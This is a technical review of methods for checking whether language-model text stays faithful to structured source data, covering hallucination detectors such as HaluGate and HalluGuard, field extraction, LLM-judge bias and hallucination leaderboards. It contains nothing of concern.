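Satisfaction ratings may not reveal that explanations are generic. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US retirement benefits. One group got explanations with useful information, another got explanations that only restated known facts, and a third got none. In a later test without help, the first group made smaller errors than the second, and the second did no better than the third. Yet people rated the two kinds of explanation as equally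 satisfying. The study tested learning rather than responses to alarms, but a developer who wants to know whether explanations help should measure what operators do with them.

### Whether the model could make the decision itself

Klymenko also asked the four models to find the cause themselves. The detectors were right in 90.0% of the 260 incidents. The models were right in 47% to 59% when they received the detectors' evidence without the verdict, and in 5% to 41% when they received only the readings. With the readings alone, Llama named the instrument as the cause in 258 incidents and Qwen2.5 7B in 259, so these two models hardly used the data.

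The models were no better as a second opinion. Qwen2.5 7B, the most accurate of the four when given the evidence, found the true cause in nine of the 26 incidents that the detectors got wrong, but it also disagreed with them in 89 of the 234 they got right. The detectors were therefore wrong in about 9% of the 98 disagreements, which is no higher than their overall error rate, so an operator who checked every disagreement would do no better than one who checked alarms at random.

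The 90.0% figure is favourable because Klymenko designed both the detectors and the faults, and the test left out faults the detectors missed. When Klymenko added the same kinds of fault to recorded industrial signals, the detectors found 80.8% of them and attributed 84.5% of those correctly.

The four models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores don't show what current AI can do. *TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) gave stronger models a description of a simulated mechanical system and let them analyse its data with their own code. GPT-5.5 correctly identified which property of the system had changed, if any, in 93% of cases with little noise and 83% of cases with four times as much. The test excluded many cases that could not be decided from the data, whereas no model could reliably recognise a drifting sensor from its readings alone.

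Adding a current model to a good detector can make diagnoses less accurate. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 150 runs of a simulated chemical plant. A conventional classifier diagnosed 83.3% of the runs correctly. The models averaged 64.7% on their own and 77.4% when also given the classifier's answer. Their main mistake was keeping their own diagnosis. In 295 cases the classifier was right and the model's first answer was wrong, and the model's final answer was still wrong in 140 of them.

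Kim calculates that choosing the right answer whenever the detector or the model had it would give 92.8% accuracy, so a better way of combining them could be valuable. Until someone shows that a combination beats the detector alone, it is safer to let the detector decide and use the model only for the wording.

### When the model server fails

Klymenko simulated four kinds of server failure, with five incidents for each kind in each framework. The operator got the template in all 40 cases. The longest delay was 10.3 seconds, when the server accepted the request but never responded. The system tried three times, waiting 3 seconds each time with short pauses in between, and then showed the template. When the server's response specified a 60-second wait, the system showed the template almost immediately because its limit for such waits was 30 seconds.

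*Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (Klymenko, 2026) describes the separate software layer that sets these limits. With their default settings, the two frameworks took 181 and 243 seconds to time out when a server did not respond. If the connection closed in the middle of a streamed answer, both frameworks delivered the fragment as a complete answer and recorded a success. The format rule gives some protection, since a JSON object that breaks off has no closing brace, but a validator for plain prose could accept the fragment if every claim in it was correct.

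The limit of 10.3 seconds does not apply to Qwen2.5 32B, the model with the most specific explanations. It took 14.7 seconds for a typical explanation, so a limit of 3 seconds per attempt would reject nearly everything it wrote. Klymenko allowed 120 seconds per attempt and 300 seconds in total for the main experiment, so an unresponsive server could delay the explanation for minutes.

Klymenko suggests showing the template at once and replacing it when the model's explanation arrives, so that users don't have to wait, however slow the model is. Keeping the template's evidence on the screen and adding the model's text below it would be better still, because a generic explanation could not then replace the measurements.

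## Detectors that read the prose itself

Suppose the shop's message reads "Your desk lamp and bulbs did not ship on 3 December. The total is $84.20." Every name, date and number matches the order record, so a validator that only looks up values will pass it, but the word "not" makes the first sentence false. Such a validator can also miss problems with causes, comparisons and tone. "The bulbs held up your order" gives a cause that the record doesn't contain, "your lamp shipped before your bulbs" makes an unsupported comparison, and "your order finally shipped" hints at a delay. A developer can list forbidden phrases, as Klymenko did for sensor faults, but the list catches only the wordings that someone thought of. To check such statements, software has to interpret language, which usually takes a trained model.

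### What entailment means

A source *entails* a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the source is true. The order record entails "your order shipped in early December", contradicts "your order did not ship on 3 December", and leaves "your order will arrive on Saturday" undecided. A *natural language inference* (NLI) model, the kind that Dušek and Kasner used, sorts pairs of texts into these three groups, usually labelled entailment, contradiction and neutral.

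Counting the words an answer shares with its source is a poor way to check it. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) gives an example about quartiles, which divide sorted data into quarters. The source links the third quartile to the "lowest 75% (or highest 25%)" of the data, but the model's answer has "highest 75%". Both "highest" and "75%" appear in the source, so counting shared words would miss the error.

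### How HaluGate checks an answer

HaluGate is a detector for live traffic from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models on servers. It is part of a router, the software that passes each request to a suitable model. The blog post that introduced it in December 2025, vLLM's *Token-Level Truth*, has a simple example. A user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built. A tool returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but the model answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate then works like this:

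1. When the question arrives, a small classifier decides whether it needs fact-checking. Requests for poems, code or opinions skip the other steps.
2. Code collects the results of any tool calls. If there are none, HaluGate marks the answer as unverified and stops.
3. A detector reads the tool results, the question and the answer together. It estimates for each *token* of the answer (a word or part of a word) how likely it is to be unsupported. HaluGate flags tokens above a threshold of 0.8 and joins neighbouring ones, which gives "1950" and "500 meters".
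4. An NLI model compares each flagged passage with the tool results. A contradiction gets a severity of 4 and a neutral passage gets 2. If the tool results entail the passage, HaluGate drops the flag as a false alarm.
5. The router acts on the remaining flags. It can block the answer, put a warning in the text, put a warning in the HTTP headers (technical data sent along with the answer), or only write to a log.

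The post's examples use the headers, which users never see, so users will still read "1950" unless the application acts on the warning. vLLM Semantic Router's documentation, *Hallucination Detection*, recommends headers for development and monitoring, and blocking for high-stakes applications. None of the options removes or corrects the false claim, so a developer who wants a repair pass or a template fallback has to add it. The check is off by default.

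The classifier in step 1 makes sense for a general chatbot. It is a poor fit for a product that always puts computed facts into words, because every answer needs checking and "write a friendly message about this order" may look like a creative task. It probably doesn't save much either. vLLM puts the efficiency gain at 72.2% when about 35% of queries are non-factual, but skipping 35% of the queries should save only about 35% of the detection work if they all take equally long. A later paper on the router, *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), gives a formula for the expected cost per query:

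expected cost = C₁ + p · (C₂ + k · C₃)

Here C₁, C₂ and C₃ are the times taken by the classifier, the detector and one NLI comparison, p is the share of queries that need checking, and k is the average number of flagged passages. With the blog post's median times, one flag per answer and p = 0.65, the total is 12 + 0.65 × (45 + 18), or about 53 milliseconds, compared with 63 without the classifier. Once more than about 81% of queries need checking, the classifier adds more time than it saves.

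### Accuracy and speed

vLLM reports an F1 score of 59% for the token detector alone. F1 combines two shares:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P, the *precision*, is the share of flagged text that is hallucinated. R, the *recall*, is the share of hallucinated text that the detector flags. vLLM does not explain in the post how it measured the 59%, but HaluGate's detector follows the design of LettuceDetect. The larger version of LettuceDetect scored 58.9%, with 64.9% precision and 54.0% recall. Kovács and Recski measured this character by character on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people had marked the hallucinated passages. If vLLM took its figure from their results, it may be slightly too high, because HaluGate uses the smaller network, which scored 55.4%.

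The NLI step should remove some false alarms, but it may also drop correct flags. It checks only the passages that the detector flagged, so it can't recover hallucinated text that the detector missed. The vLLM post gives no accuracy for the two models together, so readers can't tell how much the NLI step helps. Entailment is a relation between statements, but the NLI model can receive a fragment such as "1950". It would be safer to pass on the whole sentence around each flag.

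The post gives the added delay as 76 milliseconds at the median and 162 at the 99th percentile. vLLM evidently got these totals by adding up the figures for each step. Percentiles can't be added this way, so 162 is probably too high for the short inputs it describes. The delay is greater with long inputs, since the detector alone takes about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens of context and 365 for 16,000. Each additional flagged passage also needs its own NLI comparison. The delay is still much shorter than the 2 to 5 seconds that vLLM quotes for GPT-4 as a judge, and a user already waiting several seconds for an answer would hardly notice it.

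### A test on JSON records

Most tests of these detectors use documents, but part of RAGTruth is closer to a product with a deterministic source. For that part, older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote descriptions of businesses from structured records. The records are in JSON, according to the prompts in *SOPO* (2026), a paper on another detector. About 64% of the 900 test descriptions contain at least one hallucination.

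*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) tested a rule-based check on the same descriptions. The check looks for exact matches, near matches and simple arithmetic. The table compares this check with the larger version of LettuceDetect. Both rates in the table count whole descriptions, and the false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall.

| Check | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
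|---|---|---|---|
| Token detector (Kovács and Recski) | 86.7% | about 17% | 88.5% |
| Matching rules (*Zero Hallucination, by Construction*) | 95.2% | about 91% | 77.6% |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 78.3% |

The rules did slightly worse than flagging every description, although the paper calls them a strong detector for this kind of text. The trained detector did much better, and its result is far above the 59% for marking the exact words. A faulty description often contains several errors, and the detector only has to find one. HaluGate may therefore be more useful for blocking or rewriting whole answers than for removing single claims.

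Results will probably be worse on a new product, because LettuceDetect was trained on other answers in the same collection, written by the same models from the same kind of record. It also used a threshold of 0.5, while HaluGate's default is 0.8, which should produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

### Turning the text back into fields

Instead of judging sentences, a check can extract the values from the finished text and compare them with the record field by field. Maliha and Kabir (2026), in *LLMs for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction from Structured Clinical Data*, did this offline with 1,190 patient records, each with 11 attributes such as age, cholesterol and type of chest pain. A language model wrote a short clinical report from each record, compared the report with the record and corrected it. The model then extracted the values from the corrected report and converted them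 back to the dataset's codes. Code compared the two sets of values. Categories had to agree exactly, and numbers had to differ by less than 0.5. The score for each report was

consistency = matching fields / all fields × 100

The average score was 94.61%, but only 539 reports (45.3%) matched in every field. With 11 fields, one mismatch gives a score of 90.9%, and the published figures are consistent with 596 reports having one mismatch and 55 having two. More than half of the reports therefore still had at least one mismatch after the model had corrected them.

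This does not mean that more than half of the reports were wrong, because the check can be wrong in both directions. If the model writes a value correctly but extracts it wrongly, the check raises a false alarm. If the model misunderstands a code in the same way when writing and extracting, the check passes a false statement. Maliha and Kabir don't separate writing errors from extraction errors. To do that, someone would have to read a sample of the reports, including some with perfect scores.

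Their sample report shows how an error could go undetected. It describes a patient's chest pain as "type 4, indicative of typical angina". Maliha and Kabir list typical angina first among the four categories and "asymptomatic" fourth, so the words appear to contradict the code. An extractor that copies the 4 would still produce a match. The sample also calls the patient's blood pressure "slightly elevated" and her cholesterol a risk factor, against the prompt's instruction not to add medical assumptions. No field holds such remarks, so comparing fields can't catch them.

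The tolerance of 0.5 doesn't suit every field either. It is strict for a cholesterol level of 289 but loose for ST depression, a measurement from the heart's electrical trace that doctors give to one decimal place. A recorded 1.0 would match a reported 1.4. Rounding the recorded value to the number of decimal places in the text, as Klymenko does, would avoid this.

Extraction still has two advantages over HaluGate. It finds omissions, because a field comes back empty when the text leaves out its value, and it ties each number to a role. If the extractor has to fill in a field for how long a sensor was stuck, code can reject the 40 seconds in Klymenko's example, provided the fact set has a value for that field.

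*EpiNarrate* (Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2026) combines a model-based number check with a rule-based check for omissions. The system writes summaries of COVID-19 projections from a table comparing vaccination scenarios. A language model extracts each numerical claim and looks for support in the table, the writing model's notes and an expert summary. It rejected one claim that a strategy reduced deaths "by 6.6% to 8.4%". Both numbers were in the source, but the three values were −6.6%, +0.4% and −8.4%, so deaths rose slightly in one comparison. A search for the two numbers would have missed the error. Over three rounds of projections, the check accepted 89% to 100% of the system's numerical claims, though Datta and colleagues warn that it sometimes rejects correct calculations. It may also accept wrong ones, since the writing model's notes count as support.

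The *row-coverage check* needs no model. Before each bullet point, the writing model has to list in its notes the identifiers of the comparisons it is using. Code collects these identifiers and reports any comparison whose identifier is missing. This takes little compute, but the code searches only the notes, so it can't detect a comparison that the model lists there and leaves out of the published text.

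### A small model trained to check claims

A developer can also use a small language model trained for checking. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 4 billion parameters. The model receives a document and a claim, reasons about them, and returns a verdict of "grounded" or "hallucinated" with a justification. To create the training data, a larger model rewrote web pages in 18 styles and then wrote claims that agreed with each text, contradicted it or went beyond it.

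On RAGTruth, HalluGuard caught 984 of 1,266 hallucinated claims (77.7%) and wrongly flagged 1,396 of 15,045 grounded claims (9.3%). Because grounded claims were so much more common, 59% of its flags were wrong. A product that dropped every flagged claim would remove more grounded claims than hallucinated ones.

Qwen3-4B, the model that Bergeron and colleagues started from, already had most of this ability. It scored 83.7% on RAGTruth before the extra training and 84.0% after it. The score is the average of the catch rate and the share of grounded claims accepted. The training helped more on some other tests, raising the average over the whole benchmark from 73.8% to 75.7%. Reasoning mattered far more than the training, since the RAGTruth score fell by about 22 points when Bergeron and colleagues turned it off. Writing out its reasoning for every claim will also make a model much slower than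 HaluGate's detector, although the paper gives no times.

Bergeron and colleagues give no separate result for tables or JSON, and none of the 18 training styles is a table. HalluGuard may work well on such data, but a developer would have to test it. A newer paper, *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026), detects hallucinations from the internal signals of small models and matches or beats specialised checkers with up to 7 billion parameters, but it uses only the question-answering part of RAGTruth, so it also gives no result for tables or JSON.

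Volodichev and colleagues also found a serious fault in HaluBench, another common benchmark. A simple classifier based on word frequencies could separate good answers from bad ones fairly well without seeing the source. A detector can therefore score well partly by learning what a typical wrong answer looks like, so they filtered the data before using it. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors and found that their results on artificial errors differed greatly from their results on errors that models had made naturally. The best test for a product is a few hundred of its own texts, with the errors marked by people who know the data.

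### What to leave to rules

There is a good argument that a model should never get a question that code can settle, such as whether the recorded total is $84.20. Code can check this with almost no computation and gives the same verdict every time. If the verdict is wrong, a developer can find the faulty rule and fix it. A model may misread a digit, and its verdicts may change with the next update.

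In the test on JSON records, the matching rules flagged about nine in ten of the correct descriptions, which supports the usual objection that rules cannot interpret meaning. The rules failed because they had to extract each sentence's claim from free prose, which was harder than comparing two values. Tags and declared fields mostly remove that difficulty for numbers and names, but not for the words around them.

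So it seems best to let a model do the reading and let code do the comparing. The model turns a sentence into something definite, such as a status, a direction or a cause, and code checks this against the record. Extraction into fields already works this way, whereas HaluGate leaves both steps to models. For the kinds of claim in these systems, the division could look like this:

| Claim | Example | Suitable check |
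|---|---|---|
| Copied value | "The total is $84.20" | Code compares it, or inserts it in the first place |
| Calculated value | "Down 17% from your baseline" | Code repeats the calculation |
| Role of a number | "Stuck for 40 seconds" | A model extracts it into a named field and code compares |
| Negation | "Did not ship" | A model extracts the status and code compares |
| Comparison | "Deaths fell in every scenario" | A model extracts the direction and code tests every row |
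| Cause | "Stress lowered your HRV" | A model extracts the cause and code consults the permitted list |
| Addition with no matching field | "Will arrive on Saturday" | Token detector or NLI model |
| Omission | No shipping date | Code looks for empty fields after extraction |
| Tone | "Slightly elevated" | Code applies a threshold if one exists, otherwise a person decides |

Code should run first because it takes little compute and its rejections are easy to explain. A model then only has to read the texts that pass.

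Tone is the hardest of these to check, because a record seldom establishes whether a value is "worrying" or a delay "short". An NLI model will still return a label, but there may be no correct one. If the wording matters, as it does in a patient's report, a doctor can decide in advance which blood pressures count as elevated. Code can then add the word "elevated" to the fact set, and the language model only has to repeat it.

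## How the choice of judge changes measured faithfulness

Many studies measure faithfulness by comparing the average scores that an LLM judge gives to different groups of texts. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) used this method to test whether models are less faithful to false data than to true data. One judge's scores showed almost no difference, while another's showed a difference more than three times as large for the same texts.

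### True, false and fictional data

The models received their data as *triples*. A triple states one fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Battle of White Mountain | date | 1620".

The researchers started from questions and answers that Czech and Slovak speakers had written about local topics. Models are less likely to have memorised such facts than the contents of well-known benchmarks. One language model turned each question and answer into one to nine triples, and another labelled every subject and object with a type, such as person, place or date. Most sets of triples then got two altered versions:

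- In the *counterfactual* version, random entities of the same type replaced the real ones, so the battle might get the date 2013.
- In the *fictional* version, invented names replaced the real ones.

Nine open-weight models, with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters, turned the 2,847 sets of triples into 102,492 texts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language in Germany with about 25,000 speakers. A judge rated the faithfulness of each text from 1 to 5. It was instructed to accept even absurd triples as true and was not told which version it was reading.

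### Five judges compared with people

The researchers labelled 540 texts by hand and used them to improve the judge's instructions. They also labelled 108 *held-out* texts, which played no part in that tuning. They then measured how well five judge configurations agreed with their labels, using *weighted kappa*. This measure is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

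| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning texts | Kappa, 108 held-out texts | Within one point of people, tuning texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 88.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 80.9% |

Claude Opus 5 agreed best with people but was too expensive to run on all the texts, so the researchers chose Kimi K3 as their main judge. DeepSeek agreed least, even though the researchers had used it to tune the instructions. Its agreement with people fell on the held-out texts, which suggests that the tuning had partly fitted DeepSeek to the first sample. The small differences among the other four judges mean little because there were only 108 held-out texts.

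The human labels also have limits. The researchers annotated the texts themselves, and each text has only one final label. None of the researchers spoke Upper Sorbian, but they knew enough Czech and Slovak to check the facts in the Upper Sorbian texts.

DeepSeek did much better as a writer than as a judge. Kimi gave the sentences DeepSeek wrote from the triples an average score of 4.92, and the three versions differed by only 0.03. A developer can't assume that a model judges well because it writes faithfully.

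### The same texts, two conclusions

For 912 sets of triples, all three versions existed, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows how much lower the counterfactual texts scored than the factual ones:

| Judge | Faithfulness penalty | Fluency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.049 | 0.071 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.177 | 0.198 |

The faithfulness penalty for counterfactual texts is equivalent to one text in 20 losing a single point when Kimi is the judge, and more than one in six when DeepSeek is. Using only DeepSeek's scores, the researchers could have reported clear evidence that models resist false data.

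Even the smaller penalty may not be real. On the hand-labelled texts, Kimi's scores averaged 0.35 points above the human scores for factual input but only 0.16 above them for counterfactual input. This 0.19-point bias towards factual texts is about four times the penalty measured with Kimi. The bias should not be subtracted directly from the penalty, because the labelled sample deliberately included many difficult texts and had only 216 for each version. But the bias is large enough that the true penalty could be zero, or counterfactual texts could even be slightly more faithful.

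The random swaps also produced some very odd input. In one example from the judge's instructions, a national park is named "the main railway station building in Prague". A model may write a clumsy sentence about this because the facts don't fit together. The fluency penalty was larger than the faithfulness penalty, which is consistent with that explanation.

### How a judge can agree well and still favour one condition

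An overall agreement figure doesn't show whether a judge's errors fall mostly on one kind of text. Suppose a judge gives the same score as people to every factual text and to 87 of every 100 counterfactual ones, and scores the other 13 too low by one point. If half the texts are factual, the judge agrees exactly with people 93.5% of the time and is never off by more than one point. But it creates a penalty of 0.13 points for counterfactual texts, as large as the whole difference between DeepSeek and Kimi.

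The same problem can reverse a result. In an example from Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a new version of a support assistant raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The judge recognises 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, and it wrongly accepts 5% of the bad answers from both. It therefore accepts these shares of all answers:

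old version: 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 58.55%

new version: 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30%

A real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. If the judge had recognised 90% of the good answers from both versions, the measured gain would have been 1.7 points, which is too small but in the right direction. Testing more answers only makes the wrong result more precise, and correcting both shares with a single overall error rate doesn't help either.

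Differences of this kind also occur between real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports a comparison in which the judge Mistral Large overrated Gemma 3 but was nearly right about Qwen 2.5, so it exaggerated Gemma's advantage. Another judge's comparison was accurate only because it underrated both models by about the same amount and the errors happened to cancel.

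Taking a majority vote from repeated runs of the same judge is a poor solution. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors within juries of identical Qwen3 judges had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97, so the extra votes added almost nothing. Having people label some texts from each condition and comparing the judge's average error between conditions works better. This check requires only averages, and it produced Kochelka and colleagues' 0.19.

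An obvious explanation for the bias is that a judge marks a text down for false facts even when they match the source. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes such a case with GPT-4o. The source passage recommended treating toothache with motor oil and sandpaper. GPT-4o marked an answer that repeated this advice as incorrect because the advice was harmful, even though the answer matched the source. In the paper's sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with people less well than people agreed with each other (kappa 0.79 against 0.90).

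This explanation doesn't fit DeepSeek's results very well. When Kochelka and colleagues had DeepSeek classify the sentences, it often missed false ones, labeling 44.7% of the counterfactual sentences as factual. It also wasn't clearly harsher than people on the sentences it classified as false. Telling it which version it had been given raised its scores for counterfactual texts by about 0.25 points but lowered its overall agreement with people. The cause of its larger penalty is still unknown.

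### Results by model size and language

These are Kimi's average faithfulness scores. "Matching" means the model wrote in the same language as its data, Czech or Slovak, and "other" means it wrote in one of these languages from data in the other.

| Models | English | Matching | Other | Upper Sorbian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 100 billion parameters) | 4.97 | 4.97 | 4.92 | 4.85 |
| Medium | 4.94 | 4.91 | 4.87 | 4.29 |
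| Small | 4.70 | 4.45 | 4.44 | 1.43 |

Larger models were generally more faithful, but most of the gap between large and small models comes from Upper Sorbian. The gap averages 1.17 points across all four columns and 0.42 without Upper Sorbian. The judge was instructed to give a score of 1 to text in the wrong language or triples copied without forming a sentence, and small models often failed in these ways. Their score of 1.43 in Upper Sorbian therefore mainly reflects their inability to write the language rather than invented facts.

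Size doesn't reliably predict an individual model's score either. Gemma 4 31B averaged 4.94, slightly above the 4.90 of Qwen3.5 122B. The average was also lower for sets with four or more triples than for sets with one, by 0.17 points with Kimi as judge and 0.46 with DeepSeek.

### What the judges counted as errors

The researchers sorted the errors that the judges reported into six categories. DeepSeek flagged all the examples below, some of which are translated or shortened here:

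| Category | Data | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Language or format | Two facts about a Czech region | A Czech sentence instead of an English one |
| Hallucination | Austria's short name is PIENAP | A general description of Austria |
| Reversed relation | Ferdinand d'Este voices Rákosníček | Rákosníček voices Ferdinand d'Este |
| Missing information | The National Theatre's foundation stone dates from 1868 | The foundation stone dates from 1868 |
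| Wrong relation | Ľubomír Lisý's field is neurology | Ľubomír Lisý is a neurologist |
| Wrong entity | Slovakia has 15 ministries | Slovenia has 15 ministries |

Some of these are plain errors, but many readers would accept "is a neurologist". If the instructions don't settle such cases, two judges can reasonably disagree.

The judges' results differed even more on kinds of error than on scores. DeepSeek flagged hallucinations in 11.1% of the English texts and Kimi in 3.1%, but in every language except Upper Sorbian, Kimi flagged three to four times as many omissions as DeepSeek. Readers can therefore learn little from a published hallucination rate unless they know which judge was used and what instructions it was given.

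The choice of judge also affects the answer to the experiment's research question. Before writing, each model had classified its input as factual, counterfactual or fictional. With DeepSeek as the judge, the large models' measured hallucination rate was 3.2% of texts when they had classified the input as factual and 10.7% when they had classified it as counterfactual. With Kimi as the judge, the rates were 0.6% and 0.7%.

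### When a model writes the date it remembers

A few errors clearly came from the model's memory. Llama 4 Scout received 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote the correct year, 1620. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not yet been born. The paper does not report how often this happened. The low averages suggest it was rare, but a single changed date can matter a great deal in a medical or financial record.

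Kochelka and colleagues also tried adding an instruction that told the models to treat every triple as authoritative, even if it seemed false, and not to correct it or add a disclaimer. The average score fell by 0.012 points. About 89% of the texts kept the same score, and almost half were identical word for word.

This instruction had little to improve, because the original prompt already told the models to use only the triples and to preserve every number and date, and the penalty was only 0.049 points to begin with. The score of Llama 4 Scout, the model that had written 1620, fell by 0.188 points, although the researchers attribute the largest changes to formatting in Upper Sorbian. When a value must not change, inserting it with code, as SymGen does, is safer than adding another warning to the prompt.

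The type of task probably explains much of the weak effect. Sun and colleagues gave models passages that contradicted what they had learned, which made little difference when the models only had to copy a sentence. When they had to answer questions using only the passage, every model did worse than with passages that agreed with what it had learned, and GPT-5.2 lost about 31 percentage points with implausible passages. Stronger instructions changed overall scores but not this pattern. Repeating the passage in the prompt helped the models follow it.

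A product that asks a model to restate a record is probably safer than one that asks it to answer questions or give advice based on the record, because turning triples into sentences is closer to copying.

The models also lacked many of the facts. The best one classified only 54% of the inputs correctly, and the small ones scored little better than chance. If a model has never learned the date of a battle, a false date doesn't conflict with anything. The effect could be stronger for well-known facts or for plausible errors, such as a slightly wrong drug dose.

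### Whether larger models are less faithful

Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, seem from their title to have found the opposite of Kochelka and colleagues. In fact, they found that inconsistency usually falls as models grow. "Exponentially" refers to the shape of the curve they fitted:

inconsistency = C · e^(βx) + D

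Here x is the number of parameters, in billions, and C and D depend on the models and data. The rate β was usually between −1.8 and −0.6, so the first term shrinks as x grows. Even at −0.6, the slowest of these rates, about 91% of the decline has happened by 4 billion parameters, and after that the curve is almost flat. The English results above have a similar shape, with a clear gap between small and medium models and almost none between medium and large ones.

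The one exception was that inconsistency rose with model size on two datasets, about restaurants and video games, when the decoding method picked the most probable wording instead of sampling. The researchers suggest that such methods may reinforce errors in the training data, or that the larger models overfitted these narrow subjects.

Mahapatra and Garain (2024) concluded in *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* that larger models may be less faithful, based on a single metric, BARTScore. A few months later, in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024), they tested the same 12 models on the same five datasets with four other metrics and reached the opposite conclusion.

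| Study | Models | Data | Measure | Larger models were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahapatra and Garain, July 2024 | 12, fine-tuned, up to 13 billion parameters | Five English datasets | BARTScore | Often less faithful |
| Mahapatra and Garain, November 2024 | The same 12 | The same five | Four other metrics and people | Generally more faithful |
| Mahapatra and colleagues, February 2025 | 19, fine-tuned, up to 13 billion | The same five | Four metrics, no people | More faithful up to 3–4 billion, then level |
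| Kochelka and colleagues, September 2026 | Nine, prompted, up to 122 billion | Czech and Slovak facts, four languages | LLM judge, checked against people | Generally more faithful |

BARTScore measures the probability that another language model, BART, assigns to the text when given the data. It can therefore penalise an unusual but accurate phrase. The differences in score were also small. On the restaurant data, the score fell from 0.094 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to 0.089 for the 13-billion-parameter version.

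The two 2024 papers also used different decoding methods, so the metric may not be the only reason for the reversal. The November paper has the better evidence because people checked some of the texts against the data. They compared the smallest and largest models of three families on three datasets. The larger model made fewer errors in seven of the nine comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. Each comparison used only 20 texts per model, but the human checks showed the same general trend as the metrics.

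### Similarity to a reference text

The November paper's metrics also have a weakness, because at least some of them compare the output with a *reference* (a text a person wrote from the same data) instead of the data itself. One reference in the restaurant dataset calls a place "reasonably priced", although its record has no price. A model that invented the same detail would look consistent by such a metric.

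Merimi and colleagues found a clear case of this problem when testing models on ToTTo, a dataset of Wikipedia tables with reference descriptions. They measured similarity to the references with *BLEU*, which counts shared words and phrases, and faithfulness with a natural language inference (NLI) model that compared each text with the table. When they added five examples to the prompt of LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, its BLEU score rose from 11.3 to 22.0, but its average entailment score fell from 0.78 to 0.52.

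One input table contained only the year 2016, the film title *Kids in Love* and the role Evelyn. The reference also names the actress, Alma Jodorowsky. LLaDA wrote that Maisie Williams had played the role. The references for the examples in the prompt also included details missing from their tables, which may well have led the model to supply a name when the table had none.

BLEU can score an unfaithful text above a faithful one because it measures overlap with the reference. If a text copied the reference but named the wrong actress, 12 of its 14 words would match. The sentence "*Kids in Love*, released in 2016, has a character called Evelyn" is faithful to the table but shares far fewer words and phrases with the reference.

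Additional training on ToTTo raised LLaDA's best BLEU score to 24.15, the highest in the study. But when the researchers checked 30 texts from each version by hand, the share of faithful texts fell from 47% before the training to 27% after it, and the share that substituted a wrong name or other entity rose from 23% to 40%. The samples are small and the models fairly weak, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

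## Turning flagged claims into a hallucination rate

Vectara, a company that sells a hallucination detector, also publishes a leaderboard of how often language models hallucinate when they summarise articles. Vectara launched the current version in late 2025, and it works like this:

1. Each model summarises about 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sport. The longest have 32,000 tokens. The prompt forbids outside knowledge and limits each summary to 20% of the article's length.
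2. Vectara's detector, HHEM, gives every summary a score from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
3. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

A model may also refuse to summarise an article. Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate and publishes a separate answer rate, the share of articles the model did summarise. The launch charts include only models with an answer rate of at least 95%. Even at that threshold, if a model refuses 5% of the articles and hallucinates in 3.3% of the rest, its rate on the full set could be as high as 8%, because it might have hallucinated in every article it refused.

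At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. By May 2026 the leaderboard had grown to more than 100 models, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*.

These rates depend heavily on the articles. On the previous set of 1,000 articles, the lowest rates in August 2025 were 0.6% and 0.7%, according to a copy of the old table in Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*. Vectara made the new set longer and harder because the best models had become difficult to tell apart.

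Strictly speaking, these are rejection rates, and the launch post gives neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate for HHEM. With so many articles, the statistical uncertainty in a 3.3% rate is only about 0.4 percentage points, but a larger sample doesn't correct the detector's mistakes. Outsiders can't easily check for those mistakes because the articles are private and the detector is a commercial product.

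### Why the percentages of two benchmarks don't convert

Google's FACTS Grounding also tests whether answers stay within a supplied document. It has 1,719 requests with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. In the original version, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), three language models first judged whether each answer was eligible, meaning roughly that it addressed the request, and then whether the document supported it.

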